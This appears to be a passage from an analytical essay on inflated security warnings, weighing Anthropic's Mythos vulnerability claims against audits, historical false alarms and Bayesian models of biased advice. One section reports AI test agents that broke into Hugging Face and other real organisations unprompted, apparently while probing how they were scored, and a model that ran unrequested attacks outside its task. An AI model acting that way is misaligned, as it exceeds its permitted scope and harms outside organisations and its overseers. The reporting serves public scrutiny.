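
Mozilla and Cloudflare were partners in Anthropic's programme, but announcing hundreds of flaws in its own products doesn't make either company look good. Stenberg's result may reflect how thoroughly others had already searched curl. That makes it a good test of whether Mythos finds what other tools miss, but a poor guide to how many flaws Mythos would find in less carefully checked software.

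### An audit of the totals

Anthropic's update of 22 May gave far larger numbers. Partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects produced 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which Mythos rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were high or critical. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cited these rates as evidence that the findings were not "raw automated scanner outputs", but it relied on Anthropic's own summary of the reviews.

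In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) checked the totals against the public ledger in which Anthropic records what happens to each flaw. Nearly five months after the launch, only 2,736 of the 26,153 claimed findings had reached the ledger. Anthropic had reported 2,096 of those to developers without yet recording a repair. Developers had fixed 202, Anthropic had withdrawn 245, and the rest were duplicates or awaiting a report. The ledger also did not match Anthropic's dashboard, which showed 421 repairs.

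Garrity questioned Anthropic's claim that about 91 per cent of findings were real, because more findings had been withdrawn than repaired. The comparison is misleading, because Anthropic can withdraw a report much faster than a volunteer can repair a program. Withdrawn and duplicate findings made up 9 per cent of the ledger, as one would expect if 91 per cent were real. The 9 per cent figure could still rise as developers work through the other reports.

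Garrity's evidence on severity is more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. In April, Anthropic reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases, and projected from this that it had found thousands more serious flaws. Later checks by more people were less favourable, and by the maintainers' ratings Claude overstated the number of serious flaws by a factor of nearly two. VulnCheck sells a service that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it benefits if people distrust other ratings, but anyone can repeat Garrity's count.

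Schneier's complaint that almost nothing had been repaired also remained largely true. In May developers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and Anthropic explained that most were still within the customary 90 days allowed for repairs. By late summer that explanation was weaker, at least for the early reports. The other explanation was a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, since volunteers maintain much open-source software. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Even if Anthropic's totals are right, most of the flaws stay dangerous until somebody repairs them.

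### Break-ins by the developers' own test agents

The simulations had not shown whether a model could break into a real organisation. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, did so during a test. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that the intruders were probably agents it had been testing for hacking ability, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

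METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on its separate investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack, and they seemed mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests since April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) and an unreleased model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory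 national AI safety rules* (September 2026). The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

These incidents are better evidence of what AI can do than either of Anthropic's warnings. Hugging Face announced the break-in before anyone had linked it to AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate what the models could do. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted to harm they had caused, and a Senate inquiry into OpenAI followed. But developers can run hundreds of agents at once, on models and computing power that few criminals could afford, so the incidents do not show what an ordinary gang could do with a paid account.

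A later British test measured how often such behaviour occurs. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the AI Security Institute had tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its hacking filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

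### Which doubts held up

| Doubt | Who raised it | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The November report gave outsiders nothing to check | Beaumont, djnn, Easterly | Held up. Anthropic shared indicators only privately |
| AI cannot carry out a long attack with so little human help | Tentler | Did not hold up for 2026 models. Mythos finished the 32-step simulation in April, and agents broke into real organisations |
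| The attackers used ordinary tools that existing defences detect | Beaumont | Fair for the 2025 campaign, but weaker for models that find unknown flaws |
| Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws | Schneier, Stenberg | Unsettled. It was clearly better at building exploits |
| Almost none of the flaws have been repaired | Schneier | Held up through the summer of 2026 |

Djnn, an anonymous specialist quoted by The Stack, wrote that the November report "smells like bullshit" because it answered none of the questions a defender would ask. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, made the same point more politely on LinkedIn. She credited Anthropic for speaking up but asked which tasks AI had actually sped up and how often people had to step in. The 2026 incidents cannot resolve her questions because they involved newer models and no spies. They make Anthropic's account of 2025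 more plausible, but the only detailed evidence for it still comes from Anthropic.

Tentler's doubt was reasonable at the time, given how often models failed at ordinary programming. It was out of date in about five months, as can happen to any judgement about AI based on experience with current products. Doubts about what real attackers are doing with AI have lasted best. Recorded Future still found attackers using mostly familiar methods in the first half of 2026. In September Anthropic published another report on misuse, which one index of malware research tags with 37 numbered groups. As in November, Anthropic was counting activity in its own records, and each group may have used Claude for anything from a single script to a whole intrusion.

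## What the seven cases show together

The table compares Anthropic's warnings with those in the six earlier cases. Most cases include several warnings, so each entry describes the best-known one, or two if they turned out differently. A claim "held" if later evidence supported it.

| Case | Who warned | Possible gain | Existence | Magnitude | Timing | Remedy | Who checked | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
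| Michelangelo, 1992 | Antivirus makers | Sales | Held | Hundreds of times too high | Held | Free scan was enough | Reporters, IBM | Days |
| Year 2000 bug | Consultants, officials | Fees, budgets | Held | Far too high for chips | Held | Sound for critical systems | Officials, an economist | Two months; costs never |
| Cyber doom, trillion-dollar figure | Officials, contractors, McAfee | Budgets, sales | Attacks real | No catastrophe; total unsupported | No date | Unsettled | Journalists, academics | Three years for the total |
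| Connected devices | Schneier, HP | Reputation, sales | Held | Mixed | No date | Sound, adopted late | Academics, web companies | Three years |
| Pacemakers | Muddy Waters, MedSec | Profit from falling shares | Mostly held | Mixed | Repair came sooner | Update sound, unplugging harmful | US agencies | Five months to a year |
| AI-driven ransomware | MIT researchers, Safe Security | Publicity, sales | Barely held | Unsupported | Unsupported | Untested | Security practitioners | Six months |
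| Anthropic | Anthropic | Sales, influence | Mythos held; spying unconfirmed | Skill held; severity overstated | Held for Mythos | Most flaws unrepaired | British institute, VulnCheck | Weeks to five months |

Quick checks were not always independent. Three official bodies judged the year 2000 effort within two months of 1 January 2000, and all three had pressed for the preparations or organised them. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reported that a House subcommittee had found no waste in the more than US$8 billion that federal agencies had spent. Its chairman called it "independent proof" that private companies, whose boards would not have permitted waste, had also spent heavily. But those boards had listened to the same consultants and feared the same lawsuits, so their spending was weak evidence that the government's had been necessary.

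The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations had sponsored to limit the harm, then published a summary of its own effort. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its final report "Crisis Averted", which presupposes that there would otherwise have been a crisis.

### Four patterns and their exceptions

Claims that a danger existed held up more often than claims about its size. In five of the seven cases, outsiders confirmed the central weakness or ability, such as the Michelangelo code and Mythos's skill at building exploits. The most famous figures (five million infected PCs, a trillion dollars in losses and an 80 per cent share of ransomware) all proved wrong or lacked adequate evidence.

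Claims that a threat exists held up better than claims about its size, partly because one specimen can prove that a threat exists but not how far it has spread. Vague existence claims also do better than specific ones. Clarke and Knake said that hackers could black out homes, and hackers later did so in Ukraine, but the specific claim that hackers had blacked out part of Brazil failed. The expert hired by Muddy Waters's own lawyers would not support its claim about the crash attack. Some claims about size held up too, including Anthropic's claim that Mythos was far better than its predecessor at building exploits.

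The strength of the warner's motive did not predict whether the warning was false. Muddy Waters had the most direct financial stake of anyone in the table, yet the FDA confirmed its central claim. Klaus Brunnstein, whose university gave its removal tool away, made higher estimates for Michelangelo than McAfee did. The 80 per cent claim is an exception, because a company that sold AI tools helped write a paper that exaggerated the AI threat.

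Motive was more useful for predicting which part of a warning would be wrong. Muddy Waters needed investors to believe that St. Jude would lose sales, and its worst mistake was forecasting a two-year halt in sales. McAfee's customers bought his scanner because they thought their PCs might be infected, and he got the number of infected PCs wrong.

Warnings with details that outsiders could test generally did better than totals alone, which could change without any new evidence. McAfee's figure of five million for Michelangelo seems to have shrunk to one million and then widened into a range within about a month, according to Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us*. McAfee was also reluctant to name the companies the virus had hit, Smith reports, so journalists could not count the victims. McAfee and his critic Charles Rutstein both sensibly refused to give a USA Today reporter a working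 copy of the virus, but this left the reporter with only their word and no way to tell who was right.

Detail did not guarantee accuracy, however. Siegel and colleagues printed full tables for their 80 per cent figure, and Muddy Waters published a screenshot that proved nothing. In both cases the detail helped critics find the mistake. Practitioners discredited the 80 per cent figure in about six months, partly by adding up the numbers in its table, while McAfee's trillion-dollar figure, which came with no method, lasted more than three years. The comparison is loose, because the two claims were 16 years apart and critics could reach each other much faster in 2025. Anthropic's November 2025 report contained almost nothing that outsiders could test, yet nobody has shown that it was wrong.

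Interested parties also denied threats. St. Jude rejected the pacemaker report while the company's sale was pending, and the FDA later confirmed much of the report. Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would have hurt his own employer. But people sometimes played down a threat when doing so went against their own interest, as the antivirus executives Alan Solomon and Peter Tippett did with Michelangelo. An interested party's denial can also be partly right, as St. Jude's was about the screenshot.

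### Why the table gives no rate of false alarms

The number of failures in the magnitude column doesn't show that most security warnings are inflated. People remember these seven cases because they were dramatic, and a warning's fame can depend on whether it proved true.

The share of false warnings among famous cases can be very different from the share among all warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that experts issue 1,000 warnings and 100 of them are false. If one in ten false warnings becomes famous, but only one in a hundred true warnings does, there will be ten famous false warnings and nine famous true ones. Anyone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that more than half of all warnings are false, when the real share is one in ten. If the two rates were swapped, there would be one famous false warning and 90 famous true ones, and false warnings would seem to make up about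 1 per cent of the total.

The prevention paradox also makes heeded warnings hard to count. Umpleby notes that operators shut down a great deal of equipment for the change of year, and that some of it was vulnerable only at that moment, so the lack of failures in that equipment is no evidence for or against the warnings. Quiggin recalls that when the date passed quietly, "everyone claimed victory".

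Comparing people who prepared with people who did not can help, but only if the two groups really differed in how much they prepared. Commentators on Y2K contrasted an estimated £20 billion of British spending with the £1.6 million that Italy's government had supposedly spent. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* cited Gartner's explanation that the Italian figure covered only the running costs of Italy's year 2000 co-ordination. Gartner gained from defending the spending, but IDC's far larger estimate for the whole country supports Gartner's explanation.

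Most warnings are forgotten. Smith points out that at least one virus was due to go off every week of the year. Three days after Michelangelo's date, USA Today printed a list, from another antivirus vendor, of more viruses due to strike in March. Most were either variants of a single virus or rare species found only in Eastern Europe. Newsweek warned its readers about the "Maltese Amoeba", which had been active only in Ireland, and about the "Mutation Engine", which was not a virus but a tool for disguising one. Few people remember these false alarms, or the routine notices about flaws in ordinary software, most of which describe something real. Leaving out both kinds makes it impossible to say whether famous cases overstate or understate the rate of false alarms.

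### Two attempts to count

A fairer method is to take a list of warnings drawn up for another purpose, wait, and then check every one. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University did this for health risks, as J. W. Anderson explains in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book. Mazur used 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had collected for a 1977 book. He chose old cases because opinion on many of them had changed since. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false alarm rate of 42 per cent. With only 31 cases, the true rate could have been anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths even if the sample had been random. It was not random, because Lawless had listed only warnings that became controversial.

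Mazur found that warnings were equally likely to be valid whether or not sources or journalists had worked hard to publicise them. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than those from government agents or citizens' groups. Warnings that appeared on their own also proved true more often than those that appeared during other health scares.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) started from accusations of scaremongering. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, they searched for cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, lists all 88. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence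 gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. For that evidence, they relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, then on journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Vaccines and autism |
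| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The other three false alarms were the fear that a maize disease would return, a warning label for the sweetener saccharin, and American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation.

The swine flu case is useful because the prevention paradox does not apply to it. In early 1976 a new strain resembling the deadly 1918 virus infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, killing one. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate all 200 million or so Americans, but only 40 million got the vaccine. The campaign stopped after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare neurological disease, with 107 cases, six of them fatal, reported by mid-December. The virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that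 winter, so vaccinating a fifth of one country cannot explain its absence. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible, because scientists had good reasons to expect an epidemic. So the warning was wrong but not clearly inflated.

Of the 88 accusations of false alarm, only four, or less than 5 per cent, stood up, but this does not measure how often warnings were false. Only 32 of the cases ended as either a real risk or a false alarm, and four out of 32 is one in eight. The 11 alarms without regulation also include some that were plainly mistaken, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Counting all 11 as false would raise the share to 15 out of 43, or 35 per cent, but that is too high because the group also includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The result depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm,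 and Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Mazur, for example, regarded the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner considered the evidence unsettled.

Their verdict of "real risk" also required only that a hazard existed and people or nature were exposed to it. They classed acid rain as real because it had damaged some high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, although the government assessment they cite found that most forests were not known to be affected. In the terms used for the security cases, they tested existence claims, so a warning that exaggerated a real risk a hundredfold would have passed. A similar study of computer security could find very few false alarms and still miss most threat inflation.

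Other features of the study do not carry over to security either. The study would have counted Michelangelo as an alarm without regulation, because people responded by buying software, not by obeying new rules. Toxicologists can test the same chemical for decades, but attackers change their methods and owners replace their machines, so the evidence about a particular security threat may never be complete. In the health cases, the companies with most at stake usually sold the suspected product and wanted to deny the danger. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some firms recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on hazards whether or not they were real. In security, many of the people with a stake sell protection, so they have the opposite interest. St. Jude was closer to the health pattern because it sold the suspected product.

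### Threats that companies leave out

In October 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that an operator it linked to the Saudi government had put spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a student in Canada who mocked the regime on YouTube. The next day Jamal Khashoggi, a Washington Post journalist who had been planning a campaign with Abdulaziz over WhatsApp, was killed in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Citizen Lab is not a security company, and Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue in *A tale of two cybers* that companies have little reason to look for such attacks.

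Their explanation is that companies publish reports largely to advertise. A detailed account of an ingenious attack on a government or a bank shows potential customers how skilled the company is. A report about attacks on civil society, meaning activists, journalists and charities, would impress few buyers, because these groups can rarely afford the company's services and attackers can often break into their accounts with cheap, familiar tricks.

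The study tested this on 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the company reports, or 13 per cent, discussed an attack on civil society, and only 22 made one their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had detected such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018.

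The companies also concentrated on America's rivals. They named China, Russia or Iran as the attacker in 35 of the 40 cases where they attributed an attack on civil society to a state. In the independent reports those three accounted for 6 of 17 cases, and the other states included Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia.

Two examples suggest that companies sometimes left out what they had seen. APT28, a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence, appeared in 57 of the company reports, of which 15 mentioned civil society and two focused on it. Yet when one company counted the targets of an APT28 phishing campaign, 36 per cent were activists, journalists and similar groups. In the other example, Trend Micro published a list of technical clues that included an internet address containing "tibetnews". Its report described the attackers' interest in government, health care, transport and technology,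 but did not mention Tibetans.

Ignorance probably explains part of the neglect, because security companies learn most about attacks from their customers' networks. A company whose products do not run on activists' computers can overlook them without deciding to. Maschmeyer and colleagues describe the problem as omission and do not accuse companies of discriminating. Commercial incentives contribute to the neglect even when it is unintentional, because they determine whose computers the companies protect. Someone who trusted all vendor reports a little less would correct for exaggerated threats to large companies, but would still underestimate the threats to people who cannot pay.

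Nobody knows what share of all targeted attacks hits civil society, so the 13 per cent cannot be compared with the true share. The independent centres choose to study civil society, as the authors concede, and would find more attacks on it for that reason alone. One author, Ronald Deibert, directs Citizen Lab, which benefits if funders believe companies neglect these victims. But the authors published their data, so others can recount the reports. The counts also stop in 2018, three years before an international group of newspapers made Pegasus, the spyware on Abdulaziz's phone, a worldwide story.

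## How far a motive to exaggerate should lower belief

The strength of a warner's motive did not predict whether the famous security warnings were true, but it would be odd to trust a vendor as much as a bystander. Critics often go further and treat the motive as a refutation, which logic textbooks call a mistake. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* defines the ad hominem fallacy as criticising an arguer's character or circumstances instead of trying to disprove the argument. By this definition, replying that McAfee sells antivirus software does not address the claim that the Michelangelo virus had infected five million PCs.

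### Testimony and argument

The usual reply separates testimony, where listeners rely on the speaker's word, from argument, where they can follow the reasoning themselves. The Fallacy Files, a reference site on bad reasoning, gives the example of a celebrity who praises a product for money. The payment lowers the value of the praise as evidence, often to nothing. But an argument is no better or worse because the person making it stands to gain.

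According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton held that a personal attack in a debate is valid when the facts about the person bear on the conclusion. Walton's *Poisoning the Well* (2006) analyses an invalid version, in which one side uses the attack to stop the other from making its arguments at all. Yann LeCun's charge that Anthropic wanted rules to suit itself was a fair reason to ask for more evidence, but not to refuse to read any.

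By this standard, Safe Security's motive was irrelevant to the sum in the 80 per cent ransomware paper, because anyone could add up the table. It did matter to the table's labels, which readers had to trust unless they looked up the sources. Most security warnings similarly mix claims that readers can check with claims they must trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains why outsiders find such warnings so hard to judge. He calls a statement "esoteric" if a novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true, and most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric. An argument built on premises that listeners cannot check works much like testimony, so the speaker's motive matters.

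Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past record. He thinks a novice who knows only that one expert has a reason to lie and the other has none is justified in trusting the second. He adds that interests can also distort sincere opinions. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices cannot settle expert disputes for themselves, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably leave them with better-justified beliefs.

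Yap argues that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make an irrelevant attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. Someone who has just learned who paid for a study may therefore judge its arithmetic too harshly, so it is safer to check whatever can be checked before asking who gains from its conclusions.

### Bayes' rule with an example

For the part of a warning that remains testimony, Bayes' rule shows how far belief should move. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

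odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a warning is if the threat is real than if it is not. Suppose that before any warning, a threat has a 10 per cent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested source would warn 80 per cent of the time if the threat were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 10 = 8. A warning from that source raises the odds to 8 to 9, or a probability of 47 per cent.

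An interested source, such as a company that sells protection, warns more often than a disinterested one, whether or not the threat is real. If it would warn 95 per cent of the time when the threat is real and 50 per cent of the time when it is not, its warning is only 1.9 times as likely when the threat is real. The warning therefore raises the odds from 1:9 to 1.9:9, and belief from 10 to 17 per cent.

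Counting cases gives the same answer. If 100 of 1,000 possible threats are real, the interested source warns about 95 of the real ones and 450 of the other 900, so 95 of its 545 warnings are true. The disinterested source gives 170 warnings, of which 80 are true.

| What happens | Chance if the threat is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested source warns | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% |
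| Interested source warns | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| A source that always warns does so | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Disinterested source stays silent | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 2% |
| Interested source stays silent | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 1% |

A warning from a source that always warns provides no information, so belief stays at 10 per cent. It should fall below 10 per cent only if the source warns more often when a threat is false than when it is real. A motive to exaggerate makes someone warn in both cases, so it can remove a warning's value as evidence of danger but can't turn it into evidence of safety. People are therefore mistaken if a vendor's warning leads them to think a danger is less likely than they did before. The exception would be a company with a reason to hide real threats while publicising imaginary ones, perhaps because its product missed the real ones.

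When a source has a motive to exaggerate, its silence is more informative than its warning. If a company that profits from alarm says nothing about a threat, it has passed up an easy gain, so belief in the threat should drop to about 1 per cent. Statements against interest are informative for the same reason, so the antivirus executives who played down the Michelangelo virus deserved more attention than they got. Silence is informative only if the source would have known about the threat and was free to speak. The companies that failed to report attacks on activists often had no products on the activists' computers, so their silence proved little.

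An independent check changes belief far more than any adjustment for motive. Suppose a disinterested laboratory's test confirms 80 per cent of real threats and wrongly confirms 4 per cent of imaginary ones, so a positive result is 20 times as likely if the threat is real. After the vendor's warning, which leaves the odds at 1.9 to 9, a positive result raises belief to 81 per cent and a negative result lowers it to about 4 per cent. Without the warning, a positive result would have raised belief only to 69 per cent, so the warning was still useful evidence.

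### Warnings that come without proof

A warning can lower belief when it lacks proof that the source could easily have given. Suppose that when the threat is real, the interested source publishes proof with its warning 75 per cent of the time and warns without proof 20 per cent of the time. When the threat is not real, it publishes something that looks like proof 5 per cent of the time and warns without it 45 per cent of the time. Overall, it still warns 95 per cent of the time when the threat is real and 50 per cent when it is not. But a warning with proof has a likelihood ratio of 15 and raises belief from 10 to 63 per cent. A warning without proof has a ratio of 0.44 and lowers belief from 10 to 5 per cent.

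Belief in a warning should fall because proof is missing, not because the source has a motive to exaggerate, and how far it falls should depend on how easy the proof would have been to provide. Someone who has found an unrepaired flaw, as Anthropic had with Mythos, has a good reason to withhold the details. Honest sources in that situation would often warn without proof too, so its absence is much weaker evidence of exaggeration.

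Each part of a warning needs its own likelihood ratio. A claim that a virus exists usually deserves a higher ratio than a claim about how far it has spread, because a vendor might quote five million infections whatever the real number was. Someone who lowers both the starting probability and the ratio because the source is a vendor has mistakenly counted the motive to exaggerate twice.

### Where the ratio comes from

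The result in the example depends mostly on the assumption that the interested source gives false warnings 50 per cent of the time, and such sources do not publish that rate. If the rate were only 10 per cent, the warning would raise belief to 51 per cent. At 25 per cent, belief would reach 30 per cent, and at 75 per cent it would reach only 12 per cent. The size of the motive is a poor substitute for this rate, because a company with a lot of money at stake may also have a reputation to lose or a competitor ready to expose it.

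Medical research offers a rare measurement of how far an interest shifts published conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of analyses funded by non-profit bodies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. If the two groups examined equally good drugs and the non-profit conclusions were right, 62 of every 100 drugs deserved a neutral or favourable verdict, but 95 got one from the companies' analyses. On these assumptions, the chance that a drug deserved such a verdict from a company-funded analysis was at most 65 per cent, barely above the 62 per cent for all the drugs. An unfavourable verdict paid for by the manufacturer would be very strong evidence against the drug. The companies may have funded analyses mainly of their better drugs, in which case their conclusions were more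 reliable than this calculation implies.

Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be the best guide for a novice. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place can see whether one happens on the predicted day, so someone who keeps predicting them correctly must know something others don't. He concedes that novices, such as jurors in a trial, can seldom find the records of the particular experts in front of them. Records are even harder to check in security because many warnings carry no date. When forecasts can be checked, the record is useful but can be mixed, as Gartner's was on connected devices.

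### Ten warnings with one motive

If ten interested sources were each 1.9 times as likely to warn of a real threat as of an imaginary one, and nothing linked their mistakes, their combined ratio would be 1.9 to the tenth power, or about 613. That would raise a 10 per cent belief to almost 99 per cent. But sources with a shared motive tend to make their mistakes at the same time. Suppose half of all imaginary threats come with a frightening news story that makes customers want protection, and every vendor warns when this happens. The chance that all ten warn of an imaginary threat is then 50 per cent, the same as the chance that one does. If all ten also warn together of about 95 per cent of real threats, the combined ratio is still 1.9, and belief should stay at 17 per cent however many vendors join in.

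Goldman proves the general point with Bayes' rule. Once X has said that a claim is true, Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Otherwise Y is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. His extreme examples are a guru's devoted followers and people who pass on a rumour. But Y need not copy X every time. If Y follows X on 40 per cent of occasions, and does so equally often whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement still adds no evidence.

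A second warning that is only partly independent of the first raises belief, but by less than a fully independent one would. Suppose that after one vendor has warned, a second would warn 95 per cent of the time if the first were right and 80 per cent if it were wrong. The second warning then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and raises belief from 17 to 20 per cent. If the two vendors were fully independent, it would raise belief to 29 per cent.

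The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, novices may assume that experts form their opinions independently, and so may go by how many experts hold each view. Goldman disagreed because experts in the same field often learn from the same third person, even if they never influence each other. He also warned that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and that novices will struggle to detect a bias that a whole field shares.

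A second opinion adds weight if its author reached it independently, or examined the first person's reasons and looked seriously for faults in them. In the vendor example, one company that disagreed with the others would be more informative than nine that agreed. It helps to check where each warning's facts came from, since ten reports based on the same survey provide only that survey's evidence.

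### What a biased adviser can credibly say

So far the source could only warn or stay silent. Real warnings come in grades such as "moderate" or "critical", and the source chooses the grade. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theories of direct communication into two groups. In the first, advisers can withhold facts but cannot lie, because others can verify what they disclose. In the second, which economists call cheap talk, messages cost nothing to send and nobody can check them.

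The standard account of cheap talk is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). It models an adviser who knows the true situation and a decision maker who must rely on the adviser's message, when the two want somewhat different things. In the model, the adviser reports only a range that contains the truth, never the exact value. The closer the two sides' interests, the more informative the advice can be. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identified incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem.

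A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare includes a simple case that fits a security consultant and a customer. The danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The customer wants to spend an amount that matches the danger, and the consultant always wants the customer to spend slightly more. Both know the difference, b. If the customer believed exact figures, a consultant who saw a danger of 0.5 would report 0.5 + b to get the spending the consultant prefers. The customer would expect this, so exact figures cannot be credible.

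A customer can still believe a consultant with a motive to exaggerate if the consultant says only "low" or "high". Suppose the consultant says "low" for any danger below a threshold t and "high" for any danger above it. The customer responds by spending the average of the band, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". This arrangement lasts only if a consultant who sees a danger of exactly t has no preference between the two messages. That consultant wants spending of t + b, where b is the extra spending the consultant prefers, so t + b must be halfway between the customer's two responses. This gives t = ½ − 2b.

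With a bias of b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.3, and the customer spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A consultant who sees a danger of 0.2 wants spending of 0.3, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65. Saying "high" would make the customer spend more than even the consultant wants, so the consultant truthfully says "low". A smaller bias allows more bands, and with b = 0.05 there can be three, from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. If b is a quarter or more, the customer can learn nothing from the consultant.

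The top band is the widest. In the example with b = 0.1, a severity rating of "high" covers 70 per cent of all cases, so a customer should treat it as an average case in that band, not the worst one. The model also suggests that vagueness in a source with a motive to exaggerate is no sign of dishonesty, because a rough category may be all that the source can credibly convey. An exact number that nobody can check adds nothing to the category, so readers gained no information when the press turned McAfee's range into a single figure.

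The result depends on assumptions that often fail in security. The customer must know how large the bias is, and few newspaper readers in 1992 did. The consultant must also want only a little more spending than the customer does. Someone who gains from every extra dollar, whatever the danger, has no reason to say "low". The lecturer compares such a person to a job applicant, who will always claim to be a good worker. Even when informative advice is possible, the consultant has no reason to give it if the customer ignores all advice.

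### When rival interests bring out the truth

Much more information can come out when others can verify it. Suppose that laboratories grade every heart monitor from A to D for security, and that manufacturers may hide a grade but cannot alter it. The makers of A-grade monitors publish their results. Buyers then assume that a silent manufacturer has a B, C or D, so those with a B publish to avoid being judged by the average of the three, and then those with a C do the same. In the end only the makers of D-grade monitors stay silent, and buyers can infer the grade from the silence. Economists call this unravelling. It can happen even with a single manufacturer, but only if buyers know that the grades exist and draw the worst conclusion from silence.

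In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about the issues and about what the parties want. Otherwise, competition is generally not enough. However, it can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision maker is trying to serve the parties' own welfare. In other settings, good decisions require both competition and a sceptical audience.

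Muddy Waters and St. Jude had opposed interests, and their fight exposed both the faulty screenshot and the fact that a bedside monitor could send commands to an implant. But rivals can reveal only what they know, and the fight did not expose the outside assessment that St. Jude had commissioned in 2014 because Muddy Waters had no copy. Opposed interests can also be absent. Before 2000, the interests of consultants, equipment makers and anxious managers mostly aligned.

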